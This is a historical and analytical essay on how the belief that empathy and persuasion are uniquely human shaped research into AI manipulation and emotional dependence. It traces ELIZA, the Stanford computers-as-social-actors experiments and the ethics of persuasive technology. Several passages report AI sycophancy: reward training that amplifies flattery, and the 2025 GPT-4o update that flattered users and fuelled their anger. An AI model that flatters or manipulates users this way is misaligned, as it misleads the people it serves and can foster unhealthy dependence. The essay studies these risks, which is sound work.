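# How the belief that empathy and persuasion were uniquely human shaped AI risk priorities

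## The belief, the risks and what would count as delay

In the decades after 1950, many economists, clinicians and technologists held some version of the belief that empathy and persuasion are uniquely human. On this view, machines may calculate, keep records and perhaps drive, but only a person can comfort a patient or win over a customer. Ciriello and Chen write in *Humanising AI could lead us to dehumanise ourselves* (2024), "For most of our history, we believed empathy was a uniquely human trait". Many people now take their troubles to chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

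A machine that can influence people's feelings and decisions can also manipulate them, make them emotionally dependent, or trick them into handing over money or passwords. Researchers who thought such a machine was impossible had little reason to prepare for it. Did the belief actually delay work on these risks?

Whether this belief shaped research priorities matters because a field never has enough people to study every danger, so it ranks them. If researchers assume that machines cannot do something, they leave the dangers that depend on it off the list, and nobody estimates how likely those dangers are or runs the experiment that would correct the assumption. But a mistaken belief is also an appealing explanation in hindsight. If the people who set priorities never held the belief, or had nothing to study yet, correcting it would change very little.

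### Three claims under one name

"Machines can't do empathy" can mean several things, and they have different consequences for risk.

The capability claim is that machines cannot persuade, comfort or bond with people as well as humans can. British family doctors provide a clear example. Charlotte Blease and colleagues surveyed general practitioners for *Computerization and the future of primary care* (2018), and 680 of the 720 who replied (94%) thought it unlikely that technology would ever fully replace doctors in delivering empathic care. For diagnosis, the figure was 68%. One doctor commented in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Primary Care* (2019) that "technology will never attain a personal relationship" with patients. However, the survey question was whether technology would replace the average doctor, not merely help, so a doctor who expected software to comfort plenty of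 people fairly well could still have answered "unlikely".

Economists held a milder version of this belief. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne counted "negotiation, persuasion and care" among the tasks that computers were unlikely to take over in the next decade or two. They called this an engineering bottleneck. Unlike the doctor's "never", their forecast had a date, so people at least knew when to check it again.

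The authenticity claim is that machines may imitate empathy but cannot have it, because they feel nothing. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has studied people's relationships with computers since the 1970s, is its best-known advocate. Turkle (2018) wrote in *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy* that machines "feel nothing of the human loss or love we describe to them".

The intent claim is that persuasion requires intention, so only a human behind the machine can persuade. In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) compared the computer to a rainstorm, which makes people buy umbrellas but persuades nobody because it has no purpose. He argued that since "machines do not have intentions", a computer counts as persuasive only when someone who made it, distributed it or chose to use it meant to change a person's attitudes or behaviour.

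One can hold any of these claims and reject the others. Fogg held the intent claim but rejected the capability claim. He wrote that computers work on people as "social actors", and gave the example of a children's CD-ROM whose cartoon guide praises children for eating vegetables. Turkle makes the authenticity claim but also warns that children will form emotional ties to machines. Ciriello and Chen take the same position: "While the companion may not be real, the feelings attached to it are." Frey and Osborne instead made the capability claim, arguing that software could not recognise human emotion in real time or respond to it intelligently. Their argument does not depend on whether a machine feels.

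In practice people infer one claim from another. A student quoted in *Nursing Students' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reasoned that AI has no emotions and therefore "is not capable of building such a bond" with a patient. This assumes that people bond only with what can bond back, and Turkle worries that the assumption is false. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, make the inference more carefully. A person who empathises gives up scarce time and energy, and so shows that the recipient matters. A chatbot gives up nothing and offers sympathy to everyone alike, so recipients will probably not feel it in the same way. Experiments can test this prediction, and Rubin and colleagues themselves call the question empirical.

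The capability claim is the most dangerous one to get wrong when ranking risks, because anyone who accepts it has reason to give lower priority to manipulation, dependence and social engineering all at once. The authenticity claim gives no such reason, and Turkle treated it as grounds for alarm. The intent claim falls between the two. It gives no reason to discount the danger of a fraudster with a chatbot, because the fraudster supplies the intention, but it does obscure cases where a system influences people in ways nobody planned.

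### Empathy and feeling understood

Psychologists do not agree on what empathy is. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees", one of them, Mark Davis, told the Association for Psychological Science. Rubin and colleagues use a common division into three parts. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what another person feels. Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling while knowing that it belongs to someone else. Motivational empathy is concern for the person and readiness to help. Rubin and colleagues expect AI to do quite well at recognising emotions, but hold that it lacks emotional and motivational empathy, at least in its current form.

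Whether machines lack empathy depends on which part of empathy the speaker means. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* (2026) points out that health care usually defines empathy in cognitive terms, as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Ruling out AI because it cannot feel therefore holds it to a stricter standard than the profession normally applies.

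Perceived empathy is how understood and cared for a person feels, regardless of what the other party feels. In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues set aside whether a language model can be empathic and consider only how its expressions of empathy make people feel. They also point out a gap in the evidence at the time. In one well-known comparison, health professionals judged ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions to have a better bedside manner than physicians' answers. But the professionals were bystanders, and their ratings of a kind message are weak evidence of whether its recipient feels cared for. Whether people become dependent on a system depends on what they feel, so they can grow attached to one that has no empathy of any sort.

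### Persuasion and the three risks

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use this broad sense in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* and divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. It often involves deception, which plants false beliefs, but it can also work without false statements, for example by playing on someone's guilt.

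Persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in real conversations. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, mention the selective use of facts to support a case. An experiment that records how far people changed their minds therefore measures persuasion, and a large effect alone does not show manipulation.

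Definitions can also assume intent without saying so. Both papers draw on the work of Daniel Susser and colleagues, who describe manipulation as influencing a person's decisions "intentionally and covertly". Under that definition, software manipulates people only if someone behind it means to. The two papers' own definitions don't depend on whether a machine can want anything. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by its likely effect on the reader. Jones and Bergen define strategic deception by incentives. A system deceives strategically if it can give true answers when it has reason to, but gives false ones when instructions or rewards favour them.

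Emotional dependence means relying on a system for emotional support in a way that is hard to give up and harms the person's wellbeing or other relationships. Someone who talks every night to a companion chatbot (a conversational system designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant) and is better off for it is attached, but not dependent in this sense.

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into giving up access, money or information. A familiar example is a phishing email that pretends to be from a bank. Social engineering requires less of a machine than friendship does, because a single believable message may be enough.

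### How training on approval can reward warmth

A large language model is a program trained to predict text, often on hundreds of billions of words or more. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of arbitrary text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from curated examples of instructions with good responses. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they like better, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they picked. The best-known method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If the people who compare answers like warmth and agreement, the model can learn to supply them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users'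 interests.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. A reward model first learns to give each answer a score, $r$, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people choose. In the idealised case, training then multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, where $\beta$ is how strongly the developer favours high scores. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 40% of the time, every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, and $\beta$ is 1. After training, the model agrees about 64% of the time, even though no one set out to make it flatter users. A model that started at 2% ends at only about 5%, so training has little effect on a model that already corrected the user almost every time.

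How much of this happens in real systems is less clear than the usual account suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons. People leaned towards the more agreeable answer by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the lean was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yang and colleagues tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and most of the sycophancy was already there after fine-tuning. They also note that earlier evidence conflicts on whether sycophancy starts in pre-training.

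Yang and colleagues tested only small models, however, and a consumer product can learn directly from its users' approval. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, using an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI blamed a combination of changes and said that user feedback had probably made the shift worse.

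Training a model to be warm can make it agree with users more, even when the training doesn't reward agreement itself. Ibrahim and colleagues, in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), trained models on replies rewritten to keep every fact but add reassurance, validation and the tone of a trusted friend. The models became less reliable and more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw a smaller effect when an automated judge did the grading. In one small model, grading rules that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy produced about 3 percentage points more wrongful agreement than rules that played those values down. A developer who aims only for perceived empathy may therefore also get some undue influence, a possibility the intent claim obscures.

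### A test for delay

Delay, in the sense that matters here, is the time between a risk being foreseeable and serious work on it, beyond what the state of the technology explains. Blaming the belief for a delay takes evidence of four things:

1. Someone had warned of the risk.
2. Machines had the relevant ability, or were close to it.
3. Serious work did not follow.
4. The people who set priorities gave the belief as their reason, or acted on it.

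Evidence of people's reasons for delay is the hardest to find, and without it the other evidence proves little. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and the model could evidently flatter, but the company had no pre-release evaluation that tracked the problem. OpenAI explained that its other evaluations and its user trials had looked good, and that deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. The company was already researching emotional reliance, and it showed no sign of doubting the model's abilities. If a funder had turned down a study of chatbot dependence on the ground that people do not bond with software, that would be evidence that the belief caused delay.

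Acting on the belief can count even if nobody wrote down a reason, but the action has to concern the risk. Frey and Osborne used the capability claim in a forecast about jobs. To connect that claim to the neglect of manipulation, one has to show that someone who set safety or policy priorities relied on the forecast or on the same assumption.

A time lag alone does not show any of this. Warnings about emotional attachment go back to ELIZA, a simple conversation program of the 1960s, but not every year since then should count as lost. As late as 2013, Frey and Osborne reported that no sophisticated program had convinced the judges of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which people try to tell software from a human in typed conversation. For most of that period, the capability claim was a fair description of how well machines could talk. It was wrong only as a prediction, or when people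 repeated it after the machines had improved.

Hindsight makes the lag look worse than it was, because anyone who searches fifty years of writing for an early warning will find one and will not look for the many that came to nothing. The belief may also have been an excuse, since people without the funding or interest to study a subject can say that it is impossible. Other causes, such as commercial incentives or risks that looked more urgent, could have left the same gap. A useful check is to look at people who never held the belief, such as those in Fogg's field, which began from the premise that computers do persuade. If work on manipulation came late there too, the capability claim cannot explain the delay, although the intent claim still could.

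## ELIZA and the first warning about emotional attachment, 1950 to 1979

People already denied that machines could be kind or loving before any machine could hold a conversation. Turing (1950) introduced the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through typed questions. The paper also lists things that sceptics thought no machine would ever do, including being kind, being friendly, falling in love and making someone fall in love with it.

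The list mixes claims about authenticity, such as that a machine cannot fall in love, with claims about capability, such as that it cannot make someone fall in love with it. An experiment could test that last claim.

Turing replied that the sceptics usually offered no support for their claims. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and short of storage. He compared this to an English child deciding that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He also suspected that many of them were really arguing about consciousness. If someone described how a machine might do one of these things, they would find the method "rather base" simply because it was mechanical.

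Turing took the consciousness argument from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no mechanism could feel pleasure or grief. Jefferson accepted that a machine might artificially signal such feelings, which he called "an easy contrivance".

Turing's reply weakens the sceptics' reasoning without showing their conclusion was wrong. He admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view. He also thought that a machine's inability to enjoy ordinary pleasures would make it harder for people to befriend it the way they befriend each other.

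### How ELIZA produced a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s for a shared computer that people operated from a typewriter. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes the program as separate from its "script", a replaceable set of keywords and rules. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who keeps patients talking largely by repeating their own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world. When a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking.

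Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* prints the whole DOCTOR script, so a reader can work out the program's replies by hand. In his sample conversation, the user types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here."

1. **Trimming.** The program reads from left to right. It reaches the comma without having found a keyword, so it throws away "Well".
2. **Swapping and ranking.** It changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you". "My" is also a keyword, with a rank of 2. If the sentence had contained "computer", which has a rank of 50, the program would have used the rules for "computer" instead.
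3. **Decomposition.** It tries the rules for "my" in order. The first needs a family word such as "mother" somewhere after "your", and fails. The second needs only "your". It splits the sentence into whatever comes before that word (nothing), the word itself, and whatever comes after it ("boyfriend made you come here").
4. **Reassembly.** The first template for this rule is "your" followed by the third part, so the program types, "Your boyfriend made you come here." The next time the same rule matches, it moves on to the next template, which turns the sentence into a question beginning "Why do you say your".

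The program also stores a second version of this sentence for later, because "my" was the highest-ranked keyword. Many lines later, after talking about her father, the user types only "Bullies". The program finds no keyword in this input, so it falls back on its oldest stored sentence and prints a question about whether the bullies have anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here. The reply looks as if it came from a therapist who has been listening all along and has just connected the father to the boyfriend.

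### What users did, and what later writers added

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper contains very little about users. He reported that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but not how many, or how he had tried to convince them. He explained that the program worked on people because they supplied the knowledge and insight it lacked, which helped them keep a "sense of being heard and understood". Weizenbaum saw that this sense, which is close to what researchers now call perceived empathy, came from the user.

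Weizenbaum's paper also contains the sentence "A certain danger lurks there." He was warning about misplaced trust, although in hindsight the sentence is easy to read as a warning about attachment. People were starting to base important decisions on computer output, and ELIZA showed how easily a program could seem credible.

*Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) describes how Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time, one day asked to try it. She knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum told the story as evidence that the program kept up the illusion of understanding. He did not record what she typed or why she wanted him to leave.

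The same paper gives a reason to be careful with all the early reports. Weizenbaum told new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. When they did, the replies quickly got worse. Some of what looked like emotional involvement may therefore have been people following instructions.

Later versions of the secretary story differ. Weizenbaum wrote in 1967 that she asked to use the program, but in a recording broadcast by the radio show 99% Invisible, he says he called her into his office and sat her down at the keyboard. The headline of IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* turns a polite question into a demand. In another retelling, she is outraged to learn that he could read the logs. This seems to merge her story with a separate episode in his 1976 book, in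 which he suggested recording people's conversations overnight and unnamed users accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts.

Writers have also confused the secretary with the "young lady" of the sample conversation. Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, found drafts of that conversation in MIT's archives with different wording. The woman hopes to get along with her father in a version from March 1965 and with her mother in the published one. Berry and Ciston suspect that Weizenbaum assembled the conversation from several sessions. It is better treated as a demonstration than as a record of one troubled person's behavior. They are confident that the secretary existed and used the program, and by August 2024 they believed they knew her name.

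The evidence for attachment in the 1960s consists of a few anecdotes from one observer, all about short sessions. They suggest that people treated ELIZA as a confidant even when they knew it was a program, but they can't show that anyone became dependent on it.

### Colby's proposal and PARRY

Kenneth Colby was a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on his earlier software. In 1966 he and his colleagues proposed using a program like ELIZA to provide psychotherapy in hospitals that were short of therapists. They estimated that one shared computer could handle several hundred patients an hour.

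Weizenbaum, who later became the best-known critic of machine therapy, responded mildly at first. He wrote in 1967 that psychotherapy was not his field, that the work might conceivably lead to something therapeutic, and that the technical problems were big enough to delay Colby's goal for "a very long time". This forecast about capability made the matter look less urgent.

Many clinicians were keener on ELIZA than Weizenbaum was. In a 1972 interview quoted by Berry and Ciston, he remembered psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, as "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop it for their patients. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital was more cautious and helped him hold the others off. His memory of his opponents may be unfair, but his account that they overestimated the machine is evidence against the view that clinicians ignored the risks because they thought a machine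 could never do their job.

Colby's next program, PARRY, simulated a male patient with paranoia in 1972. Its levels of fear, anger and mistrust rose or fell depending on what the interviewer typed. Colby's team had psychiatrists interview PARRY and real patients by teletype, then showed the transcripts to other psychiatrists and asked which were which. The second group was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

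PARRY succeeded partly because of its role. People expect a paranoid patient to be evasive and change the subject, so a program that has misunderstood the question can still sound right, just as DOCTOR's lack of knowledge can sound like a therapist's technique. The test showed that a program could pass for a person in distress when experts judged it through text, but it did not test whether a program could help such a person.

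### "Ought not" rather than "cannot"

By 1976 Weizenbaum was much more alarmed. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* he wrote that he was startled by "how quickly and how very deeply" people became involved with DOCTOR, and that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This book, rather than the 1966 paper, contains the first clear warning about emotional attachment.

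In a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make psychiatric judgments and may even reach correct decisions. He argues that they still "ought not be given such tasks", because they would always decide on grounds that no human being should accept. He thought that helping someone with an emotional problem required sharing in that person's experience of it. He therefore rejected Colby's proposal as immoral, and said explicitly that he was not rejecting it as technically infeasible. Some legislatures took a similar position in the 2020s, when they reserved therapy for human professionals.

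The argument combines a claim about authenticity with a rejection of one popular claim about capability. Weizenbaum believed that a computer could not understand a patient, and this worried him more because he had seen people open up to a program that understood nothing. If users had found DOCTOR cold, there would have been little need to forbid it. He held this position for the rest of his life. In an interview from around the turn of the century, which Pörksen published in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, he called it a mistake to measure human dignity by what a machine can or cannot do, and saw little point in debating feasibility.

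John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976 under the title *An Unreasonable Book*. He found it moralistic and incoherent, and warned that vehement, vague moralising invites authoritarian abuse. He thought using a program as a therapist would be moral if it cured people, but that computer science could not yet do this, and perhaps psychiatry couldn't either.

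McCarthy had a point, because Weizenbaum's principle forbids machine therapists whether or not they work, and it does little for a patient in an understaffed hospital who will otherwise see nobody. But judging a machine therapist by whether it cures people requires following patients over time and counting both the cures and the harms, including any difficulty in giving up the program. McCarthy's remark also included a claim about what programs could do in 1976, which was correct.

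### Why no research programme followed

In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum proposed a programme of experiments on how a script could sustain the belief that a human is typing, what happens when someone deliberately makes the program worse, and what people come to believe about a machine after talking to it, even when they know what it is. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built ELIZA solely as a platform for studying how people interpret machines, and cites a detailed outline of experiments in Weizenbaum's archive that never got past the draft stage. This is an interpretation of the evidence, and Weizenbaum later told the historian Pamela McCorduck a simpler story about programming tricks.

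The Massachusetts General group used ELIZA to hold one side of a conversation constant while they studied the other. They complained that arguments about whether the computer was intelligent could distract people from what they might learn from it about communication. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel worked with ELIZA and a related program, LYRIC, from 1967 to 1969. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) describes how other researchers tended to dismiss users' sense of talking to something human as a misperception. Garfinkel thought the programs drew on the ordinary work that people do to make sense of any conversation. His research could have been the start of a science of attachment to machines, but according to Shrager, Garfinkel never published this work.

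Meanwhile, the program spread without the research behind it. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a nearby consulting company, wrote a copy in the language Lisp that circulated over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. A magazine printed a version for home computers in 1977. Most people who used ELIZA used one of these copies, which had only the DOCTOR script, and thought it was a clever toy. At MIT, the main follow-up work was on teaching.

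None of these accounts shows a funder, editor or department turning down a study because they believed people could not become attached to software. The people closest to ELIZA had watched users become attached to it. Papers and archives seldom record why nobody started a project, so the belief may have discouraged researchers who left no trace. Still, the surviving evidence points more to unfinished drafts, unpublished work and a founder who turned to social criticism.

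The limits of the technology explain part of the gap. ELIZA discarded almost everything a user typed, and using it required time on a shared computer. Few people could have talked to it every night for a year, so researchers could hardly study emotional dependence, as opposed to a moment of confiding. They could, however, have run short experiments on how people respond to a talking machine. Weizenbaum had listed several that he could have run in 1966, but comparable work became a research field only in the 1990s.

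The way the two sides argued may also have given people little reason to run experiments. Weizenbaum's 1976 case against building machine therapists did not depend on experimental results, and people who agreed with McCarthy could wait until a program was good enough to cure someone.

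## Research on how people treat computers socially, 1990 to 2012

In the early 1990s, communication researchers at Stanford University began running short experiments of the kind Weizenbaum had sketched after ELIZA. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that even experienced computer users judged computers by social rules. For example, they treated a computer's praise of another computer as more valid than its praise of itself, much as people discount a colleague's boasts.

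The "computers as social actors" finding is that people apply to computers the rules they use with one another, even though they know a computer has no feelings. Someone who accepts this can still make the authenticity claim, but can hardly argue that software has no emotional effect on people.

Clifford Nass did much of this work with his colleague Byron Reeves. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes their method. They took a published finding about how people treat each other, such as "people like to be praised by other people, even if the praise is undeserved", replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiment again. By 1996 they counted 35 studies of computers, television and other media.

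### Politeness and flattery

Students judge a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks for their opinion than when an outsider does. Reeves and Nass tested whether this also happens with computers. They gave 22 people, all daily computer users and many of them programmers, a lesson on a computer that showed only text and buttons on a black-and-white screen. The computer displayed twenty facts about Americans, gave and marked a test, and then displayed a message saying that the computer had done a great job. Half the participants rated the lesson on the same computer, while the other half answered identical questions on a second computer across the room.

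People who stayed at the first computer gave it higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, such as "friendly" and "competent". Their answers also varied less, as polite answers tend to. Afterwards they all denied that they would change an answer to be polite to a computer. The researchers got the same result when they replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, and again when they replaced the text with recorded speech, which made people no more polite than text had.

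The participants' answers suggest that they were not being polite to the programmer. None said they had thought about the programmer, and those who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both. If they had wanted to spare that person's feelings, they would have been just as kind at the second computer.

In 1992 Nass described people's social treatment of computers as anthropomorphism. In 1996 Reeves and Nass rejected the word because participants did not believe that the computer was human. They argued that human brains evolved in a world where only people behaved socially, so people respond socially before they reflect, if they reflect at all. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) describes people as applying social rules to computers "mindlessly".

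The politeness result rests on very few people. The journal version, *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass et al., 1999), reports two studies, each with 30 people split into three groups. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the text version with 132 people. In the original, the summary score was 5.6 for people who stayed at the same computer and 4.5 for those who moved. In the replication, it was 5.7 for both. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. She also points out that people now expect computers to share data, so some may have been polite at both machines. The original result may also have been misleading because the groups had only ten people each. One failed replication isn't enough to decide between these explanations, and it is weak evidence about software that holds a real conversation.

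Some researchers had doubts well before that. Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, challenged the idea that talking to a computer is much like talking to a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please an interviewer presented as human than a computer interviewer. Because the capability claim compares computers with humans, a modest version of it is still consistent with these experiments. People may respond socially to a computer but respond more to each other.

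The flattery experiment bears more directly on manipulation. Nass ran it with BJ Fogg, then a doctoral student at Stanford. The Japanese paper *コンピュータのメッセージがユーザーの気分と行為選択に及ぼす効果* describes the guessing game the participants played. Each thought of an animal and answered the computer's yes-or-no questions until the computer named an animal.

In Fogg and Nass's *Silicon sycophants* (1997), a computer gave 41 people one of three kinds of feedback during a task. Some received praise they believed they had earned, others received flattery, which they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest received neutral messages. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered people felt better, thought they had performed better, enjoyed the interaction more and thought more highly of the computer. They responded much like the people who believed they had earned their praise.

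So flattery worked on people who knew it was empty. The experiment was small and measured only feelings and opinions in a single session, but it was a study of computer sycophancy a quarter of a century before the word became common in AI research. It did not test whether flattered people came to rely on the computer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later studied that question with language models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

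### From opinions to behaviour

Two other Stanford experiments measured people's behavior. In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked twelve items, including a flashlight and two quarts of vodka, by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. They then compared their rankings with a computer's and ranked the items again. The program used a fixed rule to reorder each student's list, moving the second item to fifth, for example. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement and read the same arguments.

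The researchers told half the students that they and the computer would be evaluated together. These students moved their rankings closer to the computer's, and thought its information was better and friendlier. Calling the student and the computer the "blue team" had no such effect. Because the arguments were identical, the extra persuasion came from telling students that the evaluation was shared rather than from better reasons, which is close to the kind of influence that bypasses reasoning.

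The second experiment used the rule that people should return favours. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, had 76 people look for information with a computer's help, then asked them to do as many colour comparisons as they liked, supposedly to help a computer build a better palette. Among people whose first computer had been very helpful, those who stayed with it did 11.0 comparisons on average, and those who moved to an identical machine did 5.9. People who had received poor help made more mistakes if they stayed with the same computer. Fogg and Nass suggested that designers could use the rule to change behaviour, and said that further research and debate were needed on when this would be ethical.

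Personality was just as easy to add. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave 48 people a computer with either a dominant or a submissive manner. According to Griffin's textbook chapter on this research, *The Media Equation*, both versions offered the same help with the desert problem, but one stated its advice with certainty and went first, while the other hedged and went last. Dominant and submissive people each preferred the computer that matched their own personality. A few lines of scripted text, matched to the user, were enough to produce this effect without artificial intelligence.

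### Fogg's persuasive computers

In 1997 Fogg invited researchers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, to help found a field on this basis. In *Captology*, Fogg (1997) coined the field's name from the initials of "computers as persuasive technologies". He wrote that the subject had been on the edge of education, advertising and health promotion for years, but no discipline had made it a central concern. His examples were benign, such as a pocket device that helps students spend money wisely.

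The following year, in *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg distinguished three ways in which a computer can persuade. As a tool, it makes an action easier or gives people information they can act on, as when a heart-rate monitor sounds an alarm because an exerciser has left the target zone. As a medium, it provides an experience. An exhibit in San Francisco, for example, let visitors make imaginary choices about sex and see how each affected their chances of catching HIV. As a social actor, it creates something like a relationship, so that it can give or withhold approval. Fogg's example was an imagined recycling bin that thanks people for their paper.

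He also sorted persuasive computers by where the intention comes from:

- **Endogenous intent** comes from the designer, as when a company makes a video game to teach children healthy habits.
- **Exogenous intent** comes from whoever passes the technology on. Fogg's example is a mother who gives her son an electronic organiser in the hope that he will become tidier.
- **Autogenous intent** comes from the user, such as someone who buys a calorie counter to change their own diet.

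Fogg's definition of a persuasive computer assumes that computers have no intentions of their own, so all three intentions belong to people. This assumption is useful because it directs attention to whoever profits from a slot machine and leaves a company no grounds for blaming the software.

Fogg's definition also leaves out influence that nobody designed. Reeves and Nass describe an interface in which a bug made an on-screen character vanish. Users became upset because they thought the character was angry with them and had left. No designer, distributor or user intended this, so the definition excludes it, even though it affected people's feelings. A system that learns to flatter because users reward flattery would be a larger case of the same kind. Users do not look for the intention behind the machine either. Griffin reports Nass's finding that people treat the computer itself, not its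 programmer, as the source of what they read on the screen.

Fogg thought that researchers should assess the unintended effects of persuasive technology, publish their findings, and act as watchdogs for users. But when he listed priorities for the new field, he said it should concentrate on technologies designed to persuade, which would have left nobody responsible for studying any attachment people formed to ordinary programs.

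Fogg also advised researchers to "steer clear" of comparing persuasion by computers with persuasion from other sources. A study might show that one program persuades better than one pamphlet, but the two would differ in so many ways that researchers could not generalize the result to other programs and pamphlets. This was sensible advice on method, but it discouraged the experiment that could have tested the capability claim, in which a person and a machine try to change the same opinions. A researcher in Fogg's field could know that computers persuade without knowing whether they would ever do it as well as a person.

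### Early rules for persuasive technology

The field discussed ethics from the beginning. Fogg's 1998 paper lists questionable technologies, including a slot machine that uses animation and a story to keep people gambling. Another is an installation program that seems to require registration, then dials the company's computer and transfers the user's personal information. Today this would count as a small case of social engineering, because the program deceives people to get their information. Fogg thought designers should at least avoid deception, respect privacy and enhance personal freedom.

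*Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999) turned such concerns into eight principles for designers. Designers should not pursue an outcome that would be unethical without the technology, or act from a motive that would be unethical in ordinary persuasion. They should respect users' privacy as much as their own, and take special care with any system that passes personal information to a third party. They should disclose their motives, methods and aims, and must not misinform people. They must take responsibility for every "reasonably predictable" outcome. The final principle is a golden rule that designers should never persuade people of something they themselves would not consent to be persuaded of.

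The principle on predictable outcomes partly closes the gap in Fogg's definition by making designers responsible for unintended harms that user testing would have revealed. One example is a computerised doll that cries like a baby to discourage teenage pregnancy. It might cry all night before an important exam, or a student might enjoy looking after it and want a real baby. Designers had to plan for both outcomes. However, the principles still cover only technologies built to persuade, and designers are not at fault for harms that nobody could reasonably predict.

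They rule out misinformation even when the motive is good. For example, they reject a bathroom scale that shows a teenage girl a lower weight than her real one to protect her from an eating disorder. They reason that people expect other people to lie and have some instinct for noticing it, but don't expect machines to lie and have no instinct for noticing when they do.

The rule on disclosure is weaker because it exempts cases where disclosure "would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal". The person who wants to reach the goal also decides whether it is ethical. And where disclosure would spoil the persuasion, the persuasion often works only because people don't notice it, and those cases most need a rule.

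Disclosure may also protect people less than the field hoped. Fogg believed education was the best remedy because people who know about persuasive tactics can recognise them, but participants in his own flattery experiment responded to praise they knew was empty. With only 41 participants, the experiment does not prove warnings are useless, but it gave the field a reason to test them before relying on them.

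Each year Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander asked students to invent "dark side" designs, and one came close to later worries about companion chatbots. "My Secret Pal" is a doll that tells a child its secrets. The child confides in return, and the parents can then search a record of what the child said. The design uses a friendly bond to extract information the child would otherwise have kept private. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander discussed it as a privacy problem and did not ask how having such a friend would affect a child.

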